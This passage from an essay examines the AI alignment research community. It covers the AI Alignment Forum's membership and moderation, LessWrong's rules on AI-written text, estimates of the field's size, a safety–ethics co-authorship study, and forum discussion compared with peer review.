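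A more specialised site, the Agent Foundations Forum, opened around 2015 for the kind of mathematical research that MIRI did. The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018. A test version appeared on 10 July and the full site on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

The team that ran LessWrong also launched the AI Alignment Forum. In their announcement, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they thought it could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review", though that claim needs separate evidence. Alignment research already appeared on the blogs of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and on a few other sites. But none of these suited discussion among "the 50-100 people working in the field",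 by the founders' count, and writers couldn't tell how much their readers already knew.

A field of that size is within Price's limit for an invisible college, and the founders wanted the Forum to host the kind of conversation such a college has. They considered a thought suitable if its author would mention it to a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop. Unlike a workshop, the Forum was open for anyone to read, and it launched with introductory series of posts for people who might join the field.

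Before the AI Alignment Forum launched, 34 invited users rated what they wanted to read, from 1 (one such post a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical research scored 4.4, and new machine-learning research 4.2. Informal discussion of methods, background assumptions and why people pursue particular research programmes, for which journals have little room, scored 4.1. The same users predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. By August 2021, the site had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. This was roughly two posts and nine comments a day, but from several hundred contributors. A comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites a study in which Forum posts increased much faster in number than arXiv preprints on alignment.

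### Who may post, vote and promote

Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, but only selected LessWrong content reaches the Forum. Users' rights depend on whether they are members and whether the Forum has already accepted something they wrote.

| | Full member | Non-member with accepted work | Other LessWrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post on the Forum | Immediately | After review | After review |
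| Comment on the Forum | Immediately | Immediately on their own accepted posts, otherwise after review | After review |
| Affect a post's Forum score by voting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promote other people's work from LessWrong | Yes | No | No |

Posts and users receive a score from votes, called karma, and the Forum keeps its karma separate from LessWrong's. A post can therefore score well with LessWrong's general readers and poorly with alignment researchers, or the other way round.

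Full membership is hard to get because any member can bring a non-member's post onto the Forum. Even people who do very good alignment research for a living may not qualify, and an offer is likely only after several existing members are excited about a person's work. Membership was listed as between 50 and 100 in both 2018 and 2021. An independent board that includes representatives of the main research organisations oversees major decisions.

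This makes the members gatekeepers, and the way they choose new members may admit only people who already share the majority view, a risk familiar from David's model. Members can be excited about work they disagree with, but are less likely to be excited about work on a question they consider unimportant.

### A complaint about admission

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student complained of applying three times without getting an answer. The student worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and had written a review of 70 recent papers with a co-author who was a Forum member. The co-author had to post the review and make all the corrections, because the student could not even reply to comments on it. Months after first applying, the student learned through the co-author that the moderators mostly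 chose members from people who posted on LessWrong.

The student thought this was unfair and bad for the field's reputation. Many AI researchers already considered alignment a fringe subject, and a forum closed to them would confirm that view. Academics also might not want their work to appear only on a site about rationality.

An administrator apologised and explained that a bug had stopped co-authors from commenting. The team had never meant to answer applications individually, and used them to inform its next round of invitations. But the administrator defended the closed design. Almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because open forums attract so much poor writing. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular users, and the link with LessWrong solved this by bringing in people who already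 visited that site.

The student and the administrator also disagreed about what membership was. The student wanted to take part in the discussion as freely as someone at a conference. The administrator compared membership to editing a journal or sitting on a conference committee, roles that nobody expects to get just by filling in a form. If that comparison is right, the Forum's openness should be judged by how hard it was to get work onto it. The student thought it had been easier to get a paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to do the same on the Forum.

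When the student asked, the administrator said that the team had considered the case and decided against membership without further papers or references. The administrator also said that the team might have a blind spot, because interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science journals and the moderators had missed much of their work. Interpretability has since become the largest safety topic at the three leading machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper the conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, and assigned 657 of the 2,328 safety papers to interpretability.

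The complaint led to a rule change. The administrator had first argued against a submission queue because authors resent spending dozens of hours on a post only to hear that it isn't wanted. Under the compromise, which began in August 2021, each submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and an administrator decides within three days whether it also belongs on the Forum. If it is rejected, the author gets at least one sentence of explanation. These rules are still on the Forum's information page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*.

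There are probably far fewer active gatekeepers than members. One member said in the same discussion that they had sometimes promoted comments but never another person's post. The administrator replied that a few users did most of the promoting.

### Rules on AI-written text

Because Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, they have to follow LessWrong's rules on text from language models. The first version of those rules let established users write with a model's help if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided typical AI-assistant style. First-time writers could not use any AI text, according to LessWrong. Moderators enforced the policy fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

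In early 2026 LessWrong adopted stricter rules on AI-written text. Anything that a model wrote or substantially rewrote must go into a marked block that names the model, even if a person revised it afterwards. The rule does not cover light editing, code, or facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help and then put into their own words. Software checks posts by both new and established users and rejects those that look too much like AI text.

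LessWrong's moderators justified the rules by treating a post as testimony. Readers assume that the author believes each claim and can explain why. An author who let a model write a sentence may find, when asked about it, that they aren't at all confident in it. One moderator partly disagreed and cared more about another assumption, that by posting a statement, an author vouches that it is worth other people's attention.

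Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, objected that the rules would catch careful work. Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model turn the recording into prose and then edits the result. As Nanda read the rules, several widely read posts would have needed the label, which readers would take as a sign that the text was worthless. Nanda would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog instead. The moderators replied that tidying up dictated text was fine, and that their detector had scored all the posts at zero. But they would not let authors simply declare that they stood by every word, because even experienced users had been bad at judging this.

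arXiv now leaves the vetting of computer science reviews and position papers to journals and conferences, while LessWrong relies on its detector and moderators, which lets it publish immediately. But a detector responds to style, so it can reject an idea the author understands well and accept a mistaken one the author typed by hand.

### Workshops and laboratories' own pages

Alignment researchers also meet in person. MIRI held small research workshops in the early 2010s, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico. Large AI conferences then began to host workshops. AAAI, a general AI conference, has hosted one on AI safety since 2019. NeurIPS held one on machine-learning safety in 2022, and ICML held one on interpretability in 2024. As with the early deep learning workshops,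 people attending the main conference could drop in.

Alignment researchers also hold separate meetings. FAR AI, a research non-profit, has run invitation-only alignment workshops since 2023, some of them just before NeurIPS or ICML and in the same city. The deep learning group's meeting on a free afternoon in 2007 was similar, but open to anyone. Theorists have had their own conference, ILIAD, since 2024. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), also founded in 2024, holds a conference for people who study either the dangers of advanced AI or the harms AI causes now.

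A growing share of the work appears first on the website of the organisation that did it. AI companies publish research articles and, with each major model, a long report called a system card. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, post reports on their own sites. Posting a result online gives it a public date and gets it to readers within hours, but the organisation decides what to publish and needs no outside approval. If the experiment used a model that the company has not released, other researchers can't repeat it. They depend on the company much as the British universities depended on "Grimbledon" for their lasers.

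Studies of the field itself usually appear on the forums. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which Garg posted on LessWrong on 2 December 2026, analyses the projects on offer at four training programmes. LessWrong also carried the count of conference papers earlier in the year and *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which described a database of almost 4,000 papers. These are just examples, but someone who followed the field only through journals and conferences would have missed all three.

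Such a reader would also get a lopsided picture of the research. Besides the 657 papers on interpretability, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 457 on training models to behave as intended. It found only nine on control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). The count gave each paper only one topic, so some papers on control may be among the 53 on monitoring. It also left out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research, according to the post.

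### How many people work on alignment

Estimates of the field's size depend on who is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. McAleese listed 67 active technical organisations and made an intuitive guess at the staff of each, based on its website, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

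In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted safety staff at AI companies and wrote that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the count as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI. Six months earlier McAleese had put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15, with another 10 in governance. OpenAI can hardly have multiplied its safety staff by eight in that time, so the two counts must define safety work differently.

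Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted authors at twelve AI conferences.

| Source | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Forum, 2018 | People working in the field, by the founders' estimate | 50–100 |
| McAleese, 2022 | Full-time equivalents in technical safety | About 300 |
| McAleese, 2025 | Full-time equivalents in technical safety | About 600 |
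| Olson, 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four companies | About 373 |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | Authors of safety papers only | 9,634 |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2020–2025 | The same, with at least two papers | 1,233 |

About 87 percent of the 9,634 authors had only one paper in the data. Price and Beaver found the same pattern among the NIH's biochemists. Some of these authors are newcomers who will write more, and others are students or specialists who helped with a single project.

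McAleese's figure is probably too low. A commenter noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the 2022 version to over 100 in the 2025 version, and suggested that the latest count might need to rise by another 50 to 100 percent. That would put the true figure for technical safety between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that some of the revision came from the new version's assumption that each organisation has always had its present staff. Google DeepMind, for example, is given 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year DeepMind began. This assumption inflates the early years, so McAleese's growth rate of 21 percent a year is probably too low as well.

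Even 600 people are too many for one invisible college as Price described it. They can form 179,700 pairs, about 36 times as many as a group of 100 can. The field looks more like the many small groups with a few links between them that Crane described. More than half of the organisations on McAleese's list had five people or fewer. The whole field was once about the size of the Forum, which had 50 to 100 members, but by 2021 those members were a core within a larger field.

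Training programmes and funding provide some of the links between the groups. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 of the conference safety papers, more than any other organisation it tracked. The papers acknowledged the foundation Open Philanthropy 120 times, and the next two philanthropic funders 10 and 8 times. If one funder supports most of the groups, a sparse network protects unpopular approaches less than it does in Zollman's model.

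Most of the recent growth has come from people with no visible connection to this community. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before NeurIPS 2026 had taken place. In 2019, five of the nine had a link to an organisation or funder that the study lists as dedicated to safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or about 16 percent. Correcting for the roughly one in ten links that the study estimates it missed would raise the share to about 17 percent. The other authors may still read the Forum, since a paper's acknowledgements wouldn't show that. But their careers don't depend on its members' approval, and the members may not know who they are.

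### Safety and ethics authors

AI safety research mostly concerns the dangers of more capable systems, such as deception or loss of human control. AI ethics research mostly concerns harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, and includes the fairness research that led to FAccT. Some ethics researchers think talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from present victims, while some safety researchers and engineers think calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller asked whether the two groups work together.

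The researchers began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and FAccT. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that contained the words but weren't about either subject. This left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score is the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, so 1 means purely safety and 0 purely ethics. Authors get a score from their papers in the same way. The network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links any two who have written together.

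Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1 percent, so about five out of six ties joined authors from the same group. They describe these ties as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be right because 51 percent of the authors in the network had mixed records.

The study's other percentages help show how it classified the mixed authors. Of the ties that involve a safety author, 73.5 percent are with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2 percent. For every 100 ties between the groups, this implies about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. Ties within the groups therefore make up 491 of 591, or 83.1 percent, which is exactly the overall figure and leaves no room for a third group. But the study can't have left out the mixed authors, because without them there would be no ties between the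 groups. If one author wrote only about safety and another only about ethics, they can't have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have assigned each mixed author to one side, and some of their "safety" authors must also have written about ethics.

The two groups have similar numbers of ties, so about half of all ties would fall within a group if co-authors were chosen regardless of group, compared with the observed 83.1 percent. To test the difference, Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and randomly reassigned the group labels among its members 1,000 times. Fewer than 1 percent of these shuffled networks had as much homophily as the real one.

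This test is too easy to pass because the labels and the ties come from the same papers. Suppose pairs of researchers toss a coin to choose between safety and ethics, write two papers together on that subject, and work with nobody else. Nobody chose a partner by field, but every tie joins two people with the same label, so homophily is 100 percent. Shuffling the authors' labels would lower it to about 50 percent, and the difference would look like strong segregation. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out each author's label again. Some of the 83.1 percent probably reflects a real divide, but the study doesn't show how much.

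Roytburg and Miller's other main result concerns the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety and ethics authors. They counted how many of these chains passed through the authors with the most co-authors. They then compared the real network with the shuffled-label baseline and with a second baseline, in which each author keeps the same number of ties but to random people.

| Share of shortest chains between the groups | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
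|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1 percent of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5 percent of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 1 percent, about 46 people, carry 58 percent of the chains between safety and ethics. They would carry 52.9 percent of the chains between any two groups of the same size picked at random from the network, so the divide between safety and ethics accounts for only about five percentage points. Most of the concentration exists because a few people in AI research have very many co-authors, and short chains of every kind tend to pass through them.

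Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection is fragile, because the share of chains through the top 1 percent fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. It also fell to zero in both random baselines, so the drop shows only that the removed authors included the top 1 percent. A more convincing sign of distance is that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. This gap is real but moderate, and the shuffling problem affects it too.

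The study left out preprints, forums, laboratories' own reports and workshops without published proceedings, where much alignment research appears. The network excludes alignment researchers who post only on the Forum and anyone who wrote only one conference paper. Including forum authors might well make the divide look wider, since few ethics researchers post there. It could also reveal contacts that never led to a joint paper, as acknowledgements did in political science.

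Roytburg and Miller recommend conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They hope IASEAI will do this, though they note that its call for papers still tends to separate the topics. The Harvard experiment suggests that meetings alone would add few collaborations. A rule requiring joint papers would certainly produce more of them, but some would have authors from the other side in name only, and these would look the same as real collaborations in a co-authorship network.

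### How newcomers learn what the field believes

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use interviews and documents to study the AI safety community. They use "epistemic culture" to mean the practices by which a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They trace how effective altruism, the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) and AI safety brought several communities together. They then examine how the ideas develop and spread through online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

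Of the four, only research papers could appear in a co-authorship network. Career advice and prizes reach people before they have written anything, as Delbrück's summer course did for phage research. If these are important routes into the field, newcomers may absorb its assumptions about which risks matter well before they choose co-authors, and the separation from ethics would begin at that stage.

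Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe the safety community in detail and did not examine parallel communities in depth, including those concerned with present-day harms, so their study cannot show that the safety community is unusual in this respect. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, mentors and shared assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

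One newcomer's experience on the Alignment Forum shows how much influence a central site can have. In late 2021 this person was looking for a way into the field, and the Forum's information page was the first clear advice they found. They took its list of four introductory series literally and started at the top, with a series on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, which they found confusing. For a while they did not know there was anything important to read outside the list. The list had nothing on interpretability, and the site's administrators agreed in the comments that it was out of date.

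## Forum discussion compared with peer review

Newcomers who work through the Alignment Forum's reading list soon have to judge posts that no referee has checked, guided mainly by the votes and comments under each post. The Forum's founders expected this discussion to serve the same purpose as peer review, but faster. Other alignment researchers would prefer to have referees, and one of them proposed a journal in 2021.

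### The case for forums

Wei Dai, who developed an influential theory of rational choice partly through online discussion, made the case for such discussion in *online discussion is better than pre publication peer review* (2017). Academics had argued that without peer review they would be overwhelmed by papers from cranks and ideas already refuted. Dai answered that forum readers recognise such work with little effort.

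The argument for forum discussion begins with speed, since readers see a post as soon as its author finishes it. They also choose what to read. Specialists can look through all the unfiltered work in their field, and only one of them has to comment on a promising post for the others to look at it. Readers from other fields rely on votes and comments. Because criticism is public, a critic who makes a careless objection loses reputation, while an anonymous referee does not. An author can also correct a post the day somebody finds a mistake.

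One academic disputed the claim that filtering takes little effort. This commenter wrote that academics had given up on it because it was so much work, and that the commenter had stopped doing it on LessWrong too. Dai suggested that busy academics could read only the posts with many votes or with praise from people they trusted. That would save them time, but somebody else would have to take their place among the specialists who look through the unfiltered work.

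Dai also thought that online discussion works well partly because no money depends on it. If funders awarded grants based on forum discussions, the discussions might become political. A forum could therefore get worse at judging research if it replaced peer review completely.

### The case for peer review

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, proposed a peer-reviewed journal for the field in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. Shimi thought that reviewers at the big machine-learning conferences probably gave useful comments, but not on what alignment researchers cared about. Posts on the Forum rarely got criticism as deep as a referee's report. The most careful criticism was in private Google documents, which helped only authors who knew the right people to ask. Other readers could only guess at this criticism from the names an author thanked. The journal would send each submission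 to reviewers, including at least one from another part of the field, and publish their reports with the paper.

Peer review's main advantage is that somebody has to read the paper, even if its author is unknown and its title is dull. A commenter on Dai's post recalled that two anonymous reviewers had found important flaws in an article, and thought the same people might have ignored it online. Journals also ask referees about things a casual reader can skip, such as whether earlier papers already contain the result. A journalist or funder who can't follow a comment thread can at least ask whether a paper passed review.

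Supporters of peer review also hope that referees are less influenced by fame. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), saw the appeal of a system whose anonymity can let in papers by outsiders and keep out papers by insiders, though he thought the real alternative to it was review after publication rather than backroom politics. *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready for prime time* (2016) predicts that without journals, readers would follow whoever had the most Twitter followers. It also reports a simplified experiment in which reviewing raised the accuracy of solutions from 39 to 78 percent. This shows how much a second reader can help when a problem has a known answer, but research papers usually address problems without one.

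In late 1998 the medical journal *Pediatrics* began publishing readers' letters online under the label "post-publication peer-review". The person who chose the label later called it marketing exaggeration in *the problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2012). One letter, from a grocery store clerk, corrected a paper's statistics. This supports Dai, because no editor would have picked the clerk as a referee. But an editor couldn't count on a similar reader to check the next paper.

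Shimi's plan gave up anonymity. In a small field, authors and reviewers recognise each other anyway, and Shimi claimed to have been able to identify most of the knowledgeable reviewers by the end of a doctorate. An alignment journal would therefore lose part of what Gelman valued, and reviewers might go easy on their friends. Shimi admitted this but trusted the community to criticise politely and honestly, as it already did on the Forum.

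Another commenter thought the proposal confused peer review, which is mainly quality control, with the comments that do most to advance a field, which are suggestions such as combining one person's method with another's. These suggestions come up more often in a comment section or over coffee than in a referee's report. A field could sensibly use a forum for suggestions and a journal for checking.

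### Two committees for the same papers

Peer review guarantees a paper a reading, but that reading is worth less if the verdict depends on the reviewer. NeurIPS has tested this twice by giving about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees in the second test didn't know that any paper had a duplicate.

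| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Their agreement was still better than chance, since in 2021 they agreed on 99 acceptances, while two committees picking papers at random would have agreed on about 46.

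The 2021 figures probably understate the disagreement a little. They include 118 papers that were counted as consistent because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 27 percent. However, some authors wrote a full reply only for the copy with the better scores, which may have increased the disagreement.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior committee members about the papers on which they had disagreed. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48 percent of the answers, stood by their own committee in 45 percent, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7 percent. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. These cases matter most here because peer review is supposed to guarantee that such problems are found.

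Being more selective would not have made the decisions more consistent. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, but only three were on both lists. Growth does not seem to have reduced consistency, however. Submissions rose more than fivefold between the two experiments, and the committees were about as consistent as before.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to personal opinion. They split each score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, how lenient the reviewer generally was, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. After removing leniency, they found that the other two parts varied almost equally (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

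Individual opinion may account for more than half of the variation in reviewers' scores. Averaging over three reviewers cancels some of it, so if the estimate of half were right, the average scores of two committees should have a correlation of about 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation also predicted that two committees would agree on about 63 percent of acceptances, but they agreed on only about 50 percent in both experiments. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it, and the model then counts any agreement they reach as part of the paper's quality.

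Perfect agreement wouldn't show that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree completely by choosing the papers with the most references. They argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it's better that they make different ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected everywhere. Zollman's sparse networks protect unpopular methods in a similar way.

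Forum votes might be more or less consistent than this. To find out, a forum would have to show the same post to two separate groups of voters, and no such test has been reported for the Alignment Forum.

### Scores, citations and truth

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to its 414 accepted papers. The correlation between citations and reviewers' scores was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They also found later versions of 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not at predicting which good papers would be influential. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

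Part of the difference is statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation shrinks when one of the two measures hardly varies. Referees in other fields also predicted citations better. At four leading economics journals, papers with stronger recommendations later got more citations. Among grants funded by the National Institutes of Health, research with better review scores also got more citations.

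Among accepted NeurIPS papers, reviewers' confidence was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and a paper easier to use.

A clear and popular paper can still be wrong, and its citation count is a poor test of whether it is right. Laboratories that failed to reproduce cold fusion cited the original claim, just as its supporters did. Citation counts also depend on how many people work on a subject. They are an especially poor test in alignment, where many papers make claims about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Such a paper may be cited for years before anyone can check its claims.

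### Reviewers in 2025 and 2026

The NeurIPS experiments took place before reviewers had capable language models and before the latest rise in submissions. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Submissions also doubled at IJCNN, a conference on neural networks. Scarpiniti and Comminiello (2026), in *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process*, report that it still averaged 3.44 reviews per paper, but 44 percent of the people who agreed to review were contact authors of competing papers. The organisers allowed at most one such reviewer per paper, in case anyone marked down a rival. Authors could not reply to their reviews.

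Many reviewers now use AI to write their reviews. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21 percent, as entirely AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but its software did not mistake any human review from 2022 for a fully AI-generated one. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that sorting reviews into human and AI is too simple, because many reviewers judge the paper themselves and use a model to polish the wording. The paper's percentages therefore probably understate how many reviewers had help.

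Conferences differ on whether reviewers may use models. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose that use and holds them responsible for the model's output. NeurIPS and FAccT banned models from the main reviewing tasks in 2025, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

A ban on using language models in peer review is hard to enforce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, in which organisers randomly assigned different rules on language models. The rules had almost no effect on which papers were accepted, but 22.5 percent of reviewers broke the ban. With so many violations, comparing outcomes under the different rules will understate the effect of the models themselves.

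AI reviews may be better than the ones they replace. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. The biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of the judges was an AI, and that the former editors who also judged had not read the papers as closely as an author or referee would.

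Li preferred the evidence from AAAI, which added a labelled AI review to the human ones for 22,977 papers and then surveyed the authors. They rated the AI reviews higher in more categories, but complained of nitpicking, wordiness and weak judgement of the big picture. They didn't have to answer the AI's comments, whereas journal authors normally have to answer every point. Li found no study of AI reviews where authors had to do this.

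If AI reviews are good enough, forums lose one of their disadvantages. An unknown author used to need an editor to find someone who would spend an afternoon on their paper, but now the author of any forum post can get detailed comments in minutes. Other readers still can't tell from a list of thirty possible faults whether the paper is sound, so a person has to decide which faults matter and take responsibility for that decision.

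Some reviewers want authors to answer for their work in the same way. The signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears mostly AI-generated, because they can't tell whether the authors chose the claims and would defend them. LessWrong's moderators gave much the same reason for their rules on AI text.

### Reviewing posts on the Forum

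Shimi also suggested bringing some elements of peer review to the Forum. Authors would spend a token to request a review, and administrators would assign it to a volunteer. The reviewer would earn a token by summarising the post, explaining its strengths and weaknesses, and proposing new ideas. Newcomers without tokens could earn one by writing a clear summary of existing work.

In 2021 Shimi and two colleagues tried a simpler version, without tokens. They picked a few Forum posts and wrote long joint reviews of them, as close to peer review as they could manage. This showed that careful reviews are possible if somebody treats them as part of the job. But the reviewers were volunteers who wanted the idea to work, and their handful of reviews can't show whether other researchers would do the same or whether the reviews improved later research.

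LessWrong has a larger scheme, an annual review in which users review posts that are at least a year old and vote on which have lasted. The delay helps readers judge whether an idea was useful, but it helps authors less, because they learn of mistakes at least a year after posting. Even so, the example of really useful feedback on the site that came to Shimi's mind was a review from this kind of process.

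Some alignment researchers doubt that more reviewing would help. They expect reviewers to repeat old arguments about whether a line of research is worth pursuing instead of checking its details. They also think reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to correct confused work. The second objection is too strong, because a reviewer who reasons no better than the author can still catch mistakes if the two tend to make different ones. That is a reason to choose reviewers from another part of the field, though they may know too little about the subject to check the details.

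The available figures are a poor measure of how much criticism posts normally get. Posts in August 2021 averaged about 4.5 comments, but that count includes the authors' replies and one-line remarks. The average also doesn't show how many posts received none. A better measure would be the share of posts with at least one detailed criticism from somebody who understood the subject, but nobody appears to have published it.

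One researcher told Shimi that they often went months without looking at the Forum, and had little motivation to comment on a two-month-old post when they came back. If others behave the same way, a post gets most of its criticism from people online the week it appears. Journals, by contrast, wait for the reviewers they have invited, which is partly why they are slow.

### Should review before publication go?

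The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021) that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. They propose that scientists put papers online when they consider them ready, and revise them as comments come in. Journals would then select from papers that are already public, and could use referees to do it. Much of mathematics and physics already works roughly this way.

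They judge the proposal by how efficiently it would produce knowledge. Results would come out sooner, and researchers could spend their time on papers they thought worth reading. Careers would depend less on what two or three referees predict about a paper and more on what the field eventually thinks of it. Libraries would also save money, because arXiv costs about $10 a paper to run, while a journal article costs around £4,000 to publish.

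Heesen and Bright find little evidence that science would lose much by giving up peer review before publication. Referees often disagree, and at one leading medical journal they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. They seldom detect fraud, because they read the paper without repeating the experiment. A determined author can also get almost any paper published somewhere.

They concede that outsiders would lose a sign that at least one fairly disinterested expert had approved a paper, although later selection by a journal could replace it. They also concede that readers might pay even more attention to scientists who are already famous. A good journal sometimes gets an unknown author noticed, and it isn't clear what else would.

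Heesen and Bright conclude that the evidence on every point either favours their proposal or favours neither side. But the second group includes points on which evidence is missing, and any of these could turn out to be a serious disadvantage. They acknowledge the uncertainty and call for research. For alignment, the approval that outsiders rely on is probably one of the more important points, because policymakers and companies may act on results they can't check.

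The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom makes three objections to Heesen and Bright in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022). He argues that they leave out the cost of changing to a new system, overlook some ways in which review before publication may prevent bias, and don't consider the harm from the extra papers that would appear. The last objection has more force now that a language model can produce a plausible paper in an afternoon, but less in alignment, where researchers already publish most of their work without waiting for referees.

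### More readers or better readers

Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, argue that a crowd would judge papers better than a journal does. They rely on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one. If each juror is more likely to be wrong, a larger jury does worse.

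| Readers who vote | Majority is right if each reader is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each reader is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 21 | 97% | 3% |

*Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller, 2025) uses a model to show how review by a large crowd can go wrong. Established scientists in the model favour work that agrees with their own, so they tend to misjudge revolutionary ideas. The chance that such an idea gets published falls towards zero as the jury grows. Most biochemists in the 1960s would have voted against Mitchell's theory, so a large jury would almost certainly have rejected it, while a jury of three might have accepted it by chance.

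The theorem also requires independent votes. Forum readers usually see a post's score and the earlier comments before they vote. If the first of nine readers is right 70 percent of the time and the other eight copy that vote, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. Arvan and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest designing the system to keep reviews independent, but a journal can do this by not showing referees each other's reports until they have written their own.

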